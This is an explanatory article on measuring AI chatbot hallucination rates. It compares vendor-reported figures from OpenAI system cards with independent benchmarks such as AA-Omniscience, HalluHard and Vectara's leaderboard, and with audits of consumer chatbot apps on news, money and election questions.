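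gpt-5-main made roughly 6.5 claims per answer and 9.6% of them were false, so the formula predicts an error in about 48% of answers. OpenAI reported only 11.6%, mainly because it left out answers with only minor errors. Errors may also have clustered in some answers, which would lower the percentage because an answer with four false claims counts only once.

When few claims are false, halving the claim-level rate also nearly halves the share of faulty answers. When many are false, it does much less, because an answer that had three false claims and now has one is still faulty:

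| False claims | Claims per answer | Faulty answers | Reduction in faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | 7 | 6.8% to 3.4% | 49% |
| 10% to 5% | 7 | 52% to 30% | 42% |
| 10% to 5% | 15 | 79% to 54% | 32% |
| 20% to 10% | 15 | 96% to 79% | 18% |

This could explain the claim for GPT-5.4. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses 18% less likely to contain an error. In an invented case with 15 claims per answer, reducing the share of false claims from 10% to 6.7% would reduce the share of answers with an error from about 79% to 65%, a 19% reduction. This explanation would work for OpenAI's two percentages if most of GPT-5.2's answers to these prompts contained an error, which is possible for prompts that users had flagged. The post doesn't give the underlying rates needed to confirm this, and OpenAI's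 *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination test among its baseline safety evaluations.

Another possibility is that GPT-5.4 made more claims per answer, but the evidence on answer length is contradictory. At launch, OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's answers on the health test HealthBench as 24% longer than GPT-5.2's. Seven weeks later, after updating the test, it measured them as 14% shorter.

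OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a 23% improvement in individual claims over GPT-5.4 but only 3% fewer responses with an error. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tended to make more claims. By the formula, it would have had to make roughly a quarter more per response to produce these results. For example, if answers contain ten claims each and 5% of claims are false, 40% of answers contain an error. With 12.5 claims per answer and 3.85% false, 39% do.

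In that card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's. Taken literally, this is impossible if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because the new figure would exceed 100%. OpenAI probably meant that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be wrong.

The claim-level rate matters to someone who wants one date from a long reply, while the response-level rate matters to someone who follows every step of a visa application. GPT-5.5 barely improved the response-level rate on these prompts. Its extra claims may still be worth having, since most of them could be true.

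### How errors can fall when the model knows no more

A model that writes shorter answers has fewer chances to be wrong. Based on the rates and counts of correct claims in the August 2025 chart, GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per answer, of which 1.0 was false. The newer gpt-5-main made about 6.5, of which 0.6 were false. False claims per answer fell by about 38%, but the share of claims that were false fell by only 26%. The rest of the drop came from gpt-5-main making fewer claims, and it also made 13% fewer correct claims per answer.

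OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), promises "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims", which could mean a lower count or a lower rate. Shorter answers are less likely to explain the reduction, even though the post describes the new model's answers as "tighter", because its answers to health questions got longer. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), its HealthBench answers are about 11% longer than those of GPT-5.3 Instant, and 21% longer on the version of the test for clinicians.

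OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) advertises more focused answers alongside better reliability, and Sol's answers on the main HealthBench test were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If the number of claims fell in proportion and each claim was as likely to be false as before, the share of faulty answers would fall by at most 21%. Shorter answers could therefore explain part of the reported 60% reduction, but not most of it.

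Declining to answer can produce a much larger drop in wrong answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 65% fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, mostly because it declined to answer about half the questions.

In longer answers, a model can do the same thing less visibly by leaving out its lowest-confidence details. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and one is false. If the model drops its two lowest-confidence claims, and the false one is among them half the time, the remaining eight contain an average of 0.5 false claims. The claim-level rate falls from 10% to about 6%. This helps the user if the dropped details didn't matter, but hurts if one of them was the answer to the question.

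Counting correct claims shows whether a model is leaving more out. In August 2025, gpt-5-thinking gave 7.2 correct claims per answer, 6% fewer than o3's 7.7, while its share of false claims was 65% lower. Omitting a few doubtful details could hardly explain the whole improvement. OpenAI's descriptions of its GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol tests mention claim-level and response-level rates, but no count of correct claims.

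A change in the test can also look like progress in the model. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false. By Lyubimova's account, the figure in the December card was 1.1%. Over the same four months, the share of the model's answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader, the way it divides answers into claims or the version of the model it tested. A reader who compared August's 4.5% with December's 0.8% for GPT-5.2 would calculate an 82% reduction, but the reduction was 27% in the December test, which covered both models.

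Changing the prompts alone can affect the measured hallucination rate as much as switching to a new model. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from OpenAI's GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking got between 0.7% and 1.0% of claims wrong on the public prompts from LongFact and FActScore with search on. That is about a fifth of its rate on real ChatGPT conversations in the same card. The public prompts ask for plain facts about well-known subjects, which may be easier to look up than what users ask. OpenAI also used a different grading procedure for them, which could explain some of the gap.

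### Prompts on which earlier models failed

Since March 2026, OpenAI has based several of its claims on conversations in which users flagged an error. It sensibly wants to know whether a new model fixes the errors that harmed people's experience of earlier ones. But testing on earlier models' failures tends to favour a new model, and this bias alone can produce a large reduction in measured hallucinations.

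Imagine 1,000 flagged conversations. Half contain questions that are hard for any model, and both the old and the new model get 80% of them wrong. The other half caught a peculiar weakness of the old model. It gets 60% of those wrong when it tries again, while the new one gets 10% wrong:

| Flagged conversations | Old model wrong | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 that are hard for any model | 400 | 400 |
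| 500 that exposed a weakness of the old model | 300 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 700 | 450 |

The new model makes 36% fewer errors, about the same as the reduction OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Instant on flagged prompts. But it may have just as many weaknesses of its own on questions outside the set. A fairer test would also collect conversations in which users flagged the new model's errors, then run both models on both sets.

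This selection effect probably isn't the main reason for OpenAI's reported improvements. If it were, GPT-5.5 Instant should have improved most on flagged prompts, but it improved more on high-stakes ones. OpenAI may also have chosen the high-stakes prompts partly because they were hard for earlier models, so this comparison isn't decisive. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence. OpenAI reported that the model's error rates fell by roughly 60% on all three prompt sets, including the factuality-heavy one, where an improvement limited to prompts that earlier models had failed would not show up.

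GPT-5.5, by contrast, produced only 3% fewer faulty answers on flagged prompts, so testing a model on old failures does not guarantee that it will show a large improvement. The bias may have been small in that comparison if most of the flagged errors came from models older than GPT-5.4.

### Questions to ask about a claim

A reader can find out what a percentage means by asking what the company compared and how. For the 52.5% reduction in May 2026, OpenAI's launch post and system card answer most of the questions:

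| Question | Answer for GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|
| Fewer than which model? | GPT-5.3 Instant, ChatGPT's previous default |
| Fewer per what? | Claims; the post gives no figure for whole answers |
| On which prompts? | Difficult medical, legal and financial ones |
| With search or without? | The description of the test does not specify |
| Marked by whom? | An AI grader with web access, in OpenAI's own test |

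It also helps to know the rates before and after the reduction. OpenAI's post gives only the reductions, and its system card shows the results in a chart, with a warning that they do not reflect how often errors occur in everyday use.

The claim for GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret because OpenAI's written summary of the hallucination results identifies the baseline only as "GPT-5.5 Instant". Elsewhere in the August 2026 card, OpenAI distinguishes between the original GPT-5.5 Instant, a May update and a June update. If the baseline is the original, the comparison skips two updates, and people who had been using the June version may have noticed a different change. The 60% figure applies to Sol, which OpenAI offered to Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, which improved by only about 30% on two of the three prompt sets.

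What is being counted can change as a claim spreads. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's measurement, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Its opening summary turns this into "about 68% fewer factual errors". The number of errors could have fallen by more or less than that, depending on how many each faulty response contained.

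## Do independent benchmarks agree with the vendors?

When vendors test their own products, they choose the prompts, the grader and the models to compare. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created the benchmark and that Google's model ranked first on it. The result may still be right, but readers have good reason to look for independent tests.

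Three outside tests cover three different kinds of hallucination. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of hard factual questions that models answer from memory. HalluHard, the academic test by Fan and colleagues, checks whether the sources a model cites support what it says. The software company Vectara tests whether models add information that isn't in the document they are summarising. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, and the tests' percentages are not comparable.

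| | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | HalluHard | Vectara's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 3,000 factual questions | 950 opening questions, each with two follow-ups | Summaries of supplied documents |
| What counts as a hallucination | A wrong answer where the model could have abstained | A claim whose source does not exist or does not support it; in coding, an invented package or function | A summary containing something the document does not support |
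| Web search | Off | Off, and on for two models | Not needed |
| Who pays | Artificial Analysis, which sells subscriptions and private testing | Research institutes, with support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving | Vectara |

### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that an AI system wrote 6,000 questions for the original version from academic and industry sources. The current version is smaller and private. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* states that each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools.

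*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper by Jackson, Keating and colleagues that introduced the test, makes the same complaint about benchmarks as Kalai and colleagues: most of them reward guessing. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the third figure as

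*hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).*

This rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. Among the rest, it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

Take two invented models that each face 100 questions and never give partly right answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, of those attempted |
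|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57 | 37 | 6 | 37/43 = 86% | 20 | 39% |
| Model B | 40 | 17 | 43 | 17/60 = 28% | 23 | 30% |

Of model A's 100 answers, 37 were false. Its hallucination rate is 86% because the rate covers only the 43 questions it did not get right. Someone who read that it "hallucinates 86% of the time" would probably think that 86 of the 100 answers were false.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 30 of the 43 questions it used to decline, and still gets the same 17 wrong. It then has 70 right, 17 wrong and 13 abstentions. Its hallucination rate doubles from 28% to 57%, although it makes no more errors and is far more useful.

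The better model for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Model A gives 17 more right answers than model B, and 20 more wrong ones. If a right answer adds one point for the user and a wrong one subtracts *c* points, model A scores 57 − 37*c* and model B scores 40 − 17*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 0.85, and model B is better when *c* is higher.

A programmer who wants the name of a function is better off with model A, because running the code shows at once whether the answer works, and a wrong one wastes only a few seconds. Model B is the better choice for the headphone buyer who will post the goods back without checking the law, and for a parent asking about the dose of a medicine. These users also know to look elsewhere when model B abstains, whereas model A's wrong answers look like its right ones.

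The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which is why model B comes out slightly ahead. A guess with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* − 1 points on average, so the score still rewards guessing whenever a model is more likely to be right than wrong, which would be reckless for questions about drug doses.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Model A's results are roughly those of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI reported that, in conversations where users had flagged errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false than GPT-5.4's. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. The rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

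Both results can be true because OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with its own predecessor, while critics compared it with other companies' models. The denominators also differ, since OpenAI divided false claims by all the claims the model made, including the true ones. The Decoder mentions a 14-point jump over GPT-5.4 on AA-Omniscience. If that refers to the net score, GPT-5.4 scored about 6, and GPT-5.5 did better than it on both tests.

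An OpenAI employee answered the criticism in an online discussion. The employee said that the company does not want hallucinations either, and made several points in GPT-5.5's defence:

- Web search was off, although OpenAI trains its models to use it.
- The test records only whether a model attempted an answer, so it gives no credit for "I think it's X, but I'm not sure."
- GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy.
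- With any error rate above 1%, people should verify anything important anyway.
- On OpenAI's internal test, built from prompts that had led to hallucinations before, the models had improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

The point about search is the strongest, at least for people who use ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly from memory, and Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% with web search. A model that can look things up will face far fewer questions it cannot answer, so the 86% is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT misleads people who ask it for facts. But the other companies' models had no search either, and they abstained more. How a model behaves without search also matters to people whose apps run it without search, or whose search fails.

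The point about hedging is fair in principle, since Steyvers and colleagues found that readers judge answers more accurately when the wording expresses real doubt. But hedging could explain the gap only if GPT-5.5 hedged its wrong answers much more often than its competitors did.

The defence based on accuracy is weaker than it sounds. The net scores were 20 for GPT-5.5, 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 26 for Claude Opus 4.7. Combined with the hallucination rates, they imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

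| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 |

Gemini got two fewer questions right than GPT-5.5 but made about 15 fewer errors. Hardly any user would be better off accepting those extra errors for two more right answers. Google had therefore shown that a company could build a model that gets about as many questions right with much less guessing.

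People should verify anything important, but the experiment by Yazan and colleagues showed that many don't. In the internal test, the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was substantial only when errors were counted by claim. The share of responses with an error fell by just 3%.

The reply shows that the 86% figure is not an error rate for ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's claim of improvement could be true. It does not address the criticism that GPT-5.5 was much more likely than its main competitors to make something up when it did not have the correct answer.

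### How the scores have changed since GPT-5.5

Since the spring, Google's models have started to abstain much more often, but Anthropic's have not. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the test, having removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Models' net scores fell by 2 points on average, and half of the models' scores fell by less than about 0.6 points, so the revision probably does not explain the much larger differences between the spring's models and the autumn's. Removing easy questions should also hardly affect the hallucination rate, because questions that models answer correctly do not count towards it.

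In November, Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reported that the model had the lowest hallucination rate of any that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis's own results confirm the figure, rounded to 4%, but only for the model's medium reasoning setting, which the headline doesn't mention. At the high setting, the rate was 11%, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google was offering the model only to selected users when that article came out in late October.

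Accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates are linked, so any two of them give the third. The approximate results per 100 questions are:

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
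| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra, at its max setting, also had a rate of 50%, well below GPT-5.5's 86%. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra also made fewer errors than its predecessor. Astra's rate is still far above those of Google's new models.

Claude Opus 5.5's rate is higher than Opus 4.7's 36%, even though it gives about 3 fewer wrong answers per 100 on a slightly different set of questions. It also gives about 19 more right answers per 100, which leaves fewer questions on which it could abstain.

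Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the test, 67, but a hallucination rate of more than half. It answers so many questions correctly that few remain for it to abstain on. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon at the high setting, it gives about 21 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones. By the earlier formula, Fable is the better choice unless a wrong answer harms the user nearly three times as much as a right one helps. A ranking by hallucination rate alone would put Carbon far ahead, regardless of how a user weighs right and wrong answers.

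A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%.

Even so, net scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis is only partly independent of the vendors. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* states that AI providers cannot pay for results, changes to the methods or a place on the website. But the company earns some of its income from private testing for AI companies, and it sometimes works with them before a release. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as saying that it "supported" Anthropic with the evaluation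 of Claude Fable 5.1. Latent Space, a technology podcast, reports that Artificial Analysis' early funding came from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

The company tests models through accounts that do not carry its name, so that a vendor cannot give it a better version than other customers get. It has also released a small public set of questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so outsiders can get close to the company's results by running the public set.

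### HalluHard and the effect of web search

HalluHard is closer than AA-Omniscience to how people use an assistant, because its answers are long and a second AI model, playing the user, asks two follow-up questions. Some of its legal questions come from bar exams. The medical questions come from published guidelines, the research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, and the coding questions cover four programming languages. Every prompt tells the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

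Fan and colleagues sample up to five claims from each non-coding answer. An AI judge looks up the source cited for each claim, including the full text of PDFs where it can, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The judge marks a whole coding answer as a hallucination if it contains an invented package, function or installation command.

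Accounts of what the test shows about web search are sometimes unclear, but the paper's figures are not. Search lowered the average hallucination rate of both models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without it:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
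| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search did not help everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose by about two points on legal questions, and Opus 4.5's rose by about three on coding. Both increases could easily be chance, because each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 coding answers.

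Search was much better at stopping models from inventing sources than at making them report the sources correctly. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims that the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to PDFs. The models could not open them directly, so they may have cited papers they had not read. A link that leads to a real paper on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the paper supports the claim.

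A true statement counts as a hallucination here if the cited source doesn't support it, so Opus 4.5's 30% rate doesn't mean that 30% of its statements were false. The averages also mix claim-level rates for three subjects with a response-level rate for coding. The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time after about ten hours of work, so the question is hard for people as well.

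In long conversations on legal, research and medical questions, models hallucinated more in later answers, partly because they built on their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later. Single questions can't reveal this problem. In coding conversations, models hallucinated less in later answers, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

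More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucinations. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims and references, which gave them more chances to make errors.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented ones, probably because a real but obscure paper leaves some trace in the training text, which makes a model more likely to guess. People who test an assistant by asking about a book that doesn't exist may therefore trust it too much on obscure real books if it passes.

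All the models in the February 2026 paper now have successors, so its percentages are out of date, but they can still be used to check one vendor's claim. OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 Thinking made fewer errors than earlier models, and by Lyubimova's figures it gave 21% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-5 Thinking. On HalluHard without search, the average hallucination rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a 17% reduction. The two tests count different things, so it is partly coincidence that the reductions are similar in size, but an academic group with no stake in the result found an improvement in all four subjects.

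### Vectara's test of summaries

Vectara sells software that lets businesses ask questions about their own documents, so its customers care whether a model's answers stick to those documents. For its leaderboard, Vectara asks each model to summarize a set of documents one by one, using only the document being summarized. Vectara's own grading model, HHEM, then checks whether the document supports the summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail this check.

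This tests whether the summary is faithful to the document, so the grader needs only those two texts and doesn't have to check whether the claims are true.

On 11 May 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 1.8%, for a model from the Chinese company Ant Group. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano was at 3.1%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 3.3% and DeepSeek V3 at 6.1%. Small, cheap models can do well on this test because it gives them all the information they need. AA-Omniscience requires them to recall facts instead, so when they lack a fact they can only abstain or guess.

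These scores are too old to help anyone choose among today's assistants. Vectara had recently switched to a new set of documents and, according to the website CodingFleet, had not yet tested several models on it, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. CodingFleet's table used Qwen 3.5 Flash's score in place of its successor's. CodingFleet disclosed this in a note, but a reader who looked only at the table could easily mistake the score for the newer model's.

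Fan and colleagues object that tests of this kind partly measure whether a model follows the instruction to use only the document, not just whether it tends to make things up. This criticism is fair if the aim is to predict how a model behaves when it answers from memory, but someone who pastes in a contract to learn what it says mainly needs the model to follow that instruction. A more practical weakness is that a model can avoid errors by copying sentences from the document or writing a very short summary. The leaderboard lists each model's average summary length, which helps readers notice very short summaries.

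### Which vendor claims the benchmarks can test

How useful these benchmarks are for checking a vendor depends on what the vendor has claimed:

| Vendor's claim | Most relevant outside test | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The model admits when it does not know | AA-Omniscience | How often it guesses wrongly instead, without search |
| The model knows more | AA-Omniscience | The share of hard questions it gets right from memory |
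| Its answers with web search are well sourced | HalluHard | How often the cited sources support the claims |
| It summarises documents faithfully | Vectara's leaderboard | How often it adds something unsupported |
| It makes fewer errors on our users' conversations | None directly | At most, whether another test points the same way |
| It is wrong in only a small share of everyday answers | None | Nothing |

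The benchmarks are most useful as evidence against broad claims. HalluHard's results would count heavily against a company's claim that web search had solved hallucination, at least for the models of early 2026. A rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience would disprove a claim that a model never bluffs.

Narrow claims are harder to test. OpenAI measured GPT-5.5 Instant's "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" on private prompts, with a particular grader and against one older model. A different result on AA-Omniscience would not refute that figure, because a model can get better at long medical answers and still guess when asked for an obscure date. A similar result would make an improvement more believable but would not confirm its size.

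None of the three tests uses the photographs on which models made many of their errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. The tests also bypass the consumer apps, which add their own instructions, search tools and choice of model.

The largest gap in these benchmarks is everyday questions. Like OpenAI, AA-Omniscience and HalluHard use hard questions because easy ones would not separate the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 got 12 in 100 expert questions wrong when answering from memory, but its error rate on the things people normally ask could be 1% or 5%. Vectara's documents are closer to ordinary work, but most people who ask an assistant a question don't give it a document to summarise.

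## How accurate are the chatbot apps when outsiders test them?

Most people use a model through an app, which adds hidden instructions and may search the web. The app may also pass an easy question to a faster and cheaper model, and free users and subscribers may get different models. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same thing on the same day can therefore get answers from different systems.

Outside testers can use the app as an ordinary person would, or have their own software query the model directly through a connection called an API. An API makes it practical to ask thousands of questions, but the answers may differ from those in the app.

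From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used APIs to ask Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims they were about to fact-check. For example, they asked whether a picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane was real (it was AI-generated). In five months they recorded 39 major errors. The total number of answers isn't given, so the error rate is unknown.

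OpenAI objected that an API does not give the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it about the errors. Several chatbots had switched from wrong to correct answers once Full Fact's articles were online, so Google's result does not show how its website would have answered when the claims were new.

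### Questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of the apps themselves. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Every broadcaster used the same 30 questions, taken from their audiences' questions, and some added their own.

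Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether it added a slant that the source lacked. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
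| All four | 45% | 31% |

Problems with Gemini's sourcing raised the overall figure considerably. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers had a significant issue. The four assistants were almost level on accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers.

Many of the inaccurate answers were out of date. When asked in late May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one test, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. Significant issues other than sourcing affected 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

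The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. They also began each question with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add. These requests could have affected the results, especially on sourcing.

A later test of news questions produced much higher scores. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, written over two weeks in February 2026 from BBC stories published the same day. About 88% of the 12,600 answers were right. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right.

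These chatbots were mostly newer than those in the broadcasters' test, but the task was also easier. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, and the scoring doesn't penalize bad links or missing context. When the Stanford researchers asked the chatbots to answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

Accuracy fell much further when the researchers slipped a false detail, such as a wrong attribution, into the question. Four leading models had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly. With false details, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 only 19%. Some models flagged the false detail and still chose the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. People often misremember names and dates, so a score on error-free questions probably overstates how accurately a chatbot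 would answer their questions.

Most of the errors in the main test came from searching. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found no page that was relevant enough, and in another 33% it had answered from a page on the same topic that gave different facts. When it found the right article, it almost always answered correctly. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five regional services, because searches often returned English pages instead of the Hindi article.

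Some of these errors are debatable. A BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while an English-language industry site gave 10–12%. Stanford HAI counted a chatbot's answer of 10% as wrong because the question came from the BBC article.

### Money and consumer rights

In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions on money, law, health, diet, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, using a clean browser each time. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning people to see a professional where necessary. Perplexity scored 71%, Google's AI Overviews 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. These percentages are marks out of 100, not the share of answers that were correct.

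One question, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?", contained a deliberate mistake. The annual limit for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure, which could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected it, even though Meta AI had the lowest score overall. So a tool's average score is a poor guide to whether it will get a particular question right.

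Other answers were correct for some people and wrong for others. According to AI Overviews and Meta AI, customers with slow broadband could leave any contract without a penalty. This is true only if their provider has signed up to a voluntary code.

The results also varied between products from the same company. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that AI Overviews did better than Gemini on legal and health questions but worse on money, consumer rights and travel. In response to the test, OpenAI recommended that people select ChatGPT's search tool when researching products. Users who don't know about this setting may get worse answers from the same app.

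### Rules that change or depend on where people live

After its trial, Full Fact began a more systematic benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, it put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

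Fact checkers marked the answers on five criteria:

- factuality, which includes avoiding hallucinations
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency over time and between different wordings
- civic responsibility, such as balance on political questions

The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several presented a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. There were also a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one case in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

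Asking the same questions every day helps separate errors a model always makes from those it makes only sometimes. Ten weeks of this would produce about 70 answers to each question from each model, far more repetition than in the other audits. But 22 questions cover very little of what people ask.

Election rules in the United States vary even more, often from county to county. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 with web search available. For each of ten states, the researchers asked 15 practical questions about voting and five leading questions about false or disputed claims, in English and Spanish. They queried five models through an API and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand.

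They judged 71% of the English answers to the practical questions accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, meaning the main answer was right but a voter who followed it might still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. About 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong for other reasons. Two answers from Meta's chatbot gave the election date as 4 November 2026, a day late.

GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed at 84%, and the other four scored between 61% and 66%. Each model gave only 150 of these answers, so the gap between the top two could be due to chance.

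Critics attacked GPT-5.5 for its 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, where it had to answer from memory. It came first here, where it could search and official websites had the answers. This supports OpenAI's argument that a test without search is a poor guide to how well ChatGPT answers factual questions.

In Spanish, only 55% of the answers to the practical questions were accurate and complete, and every model did worse than in English. These rates probably overstate how often models fail on questions about American elections in general, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for their recent rule changes and legal disputes.

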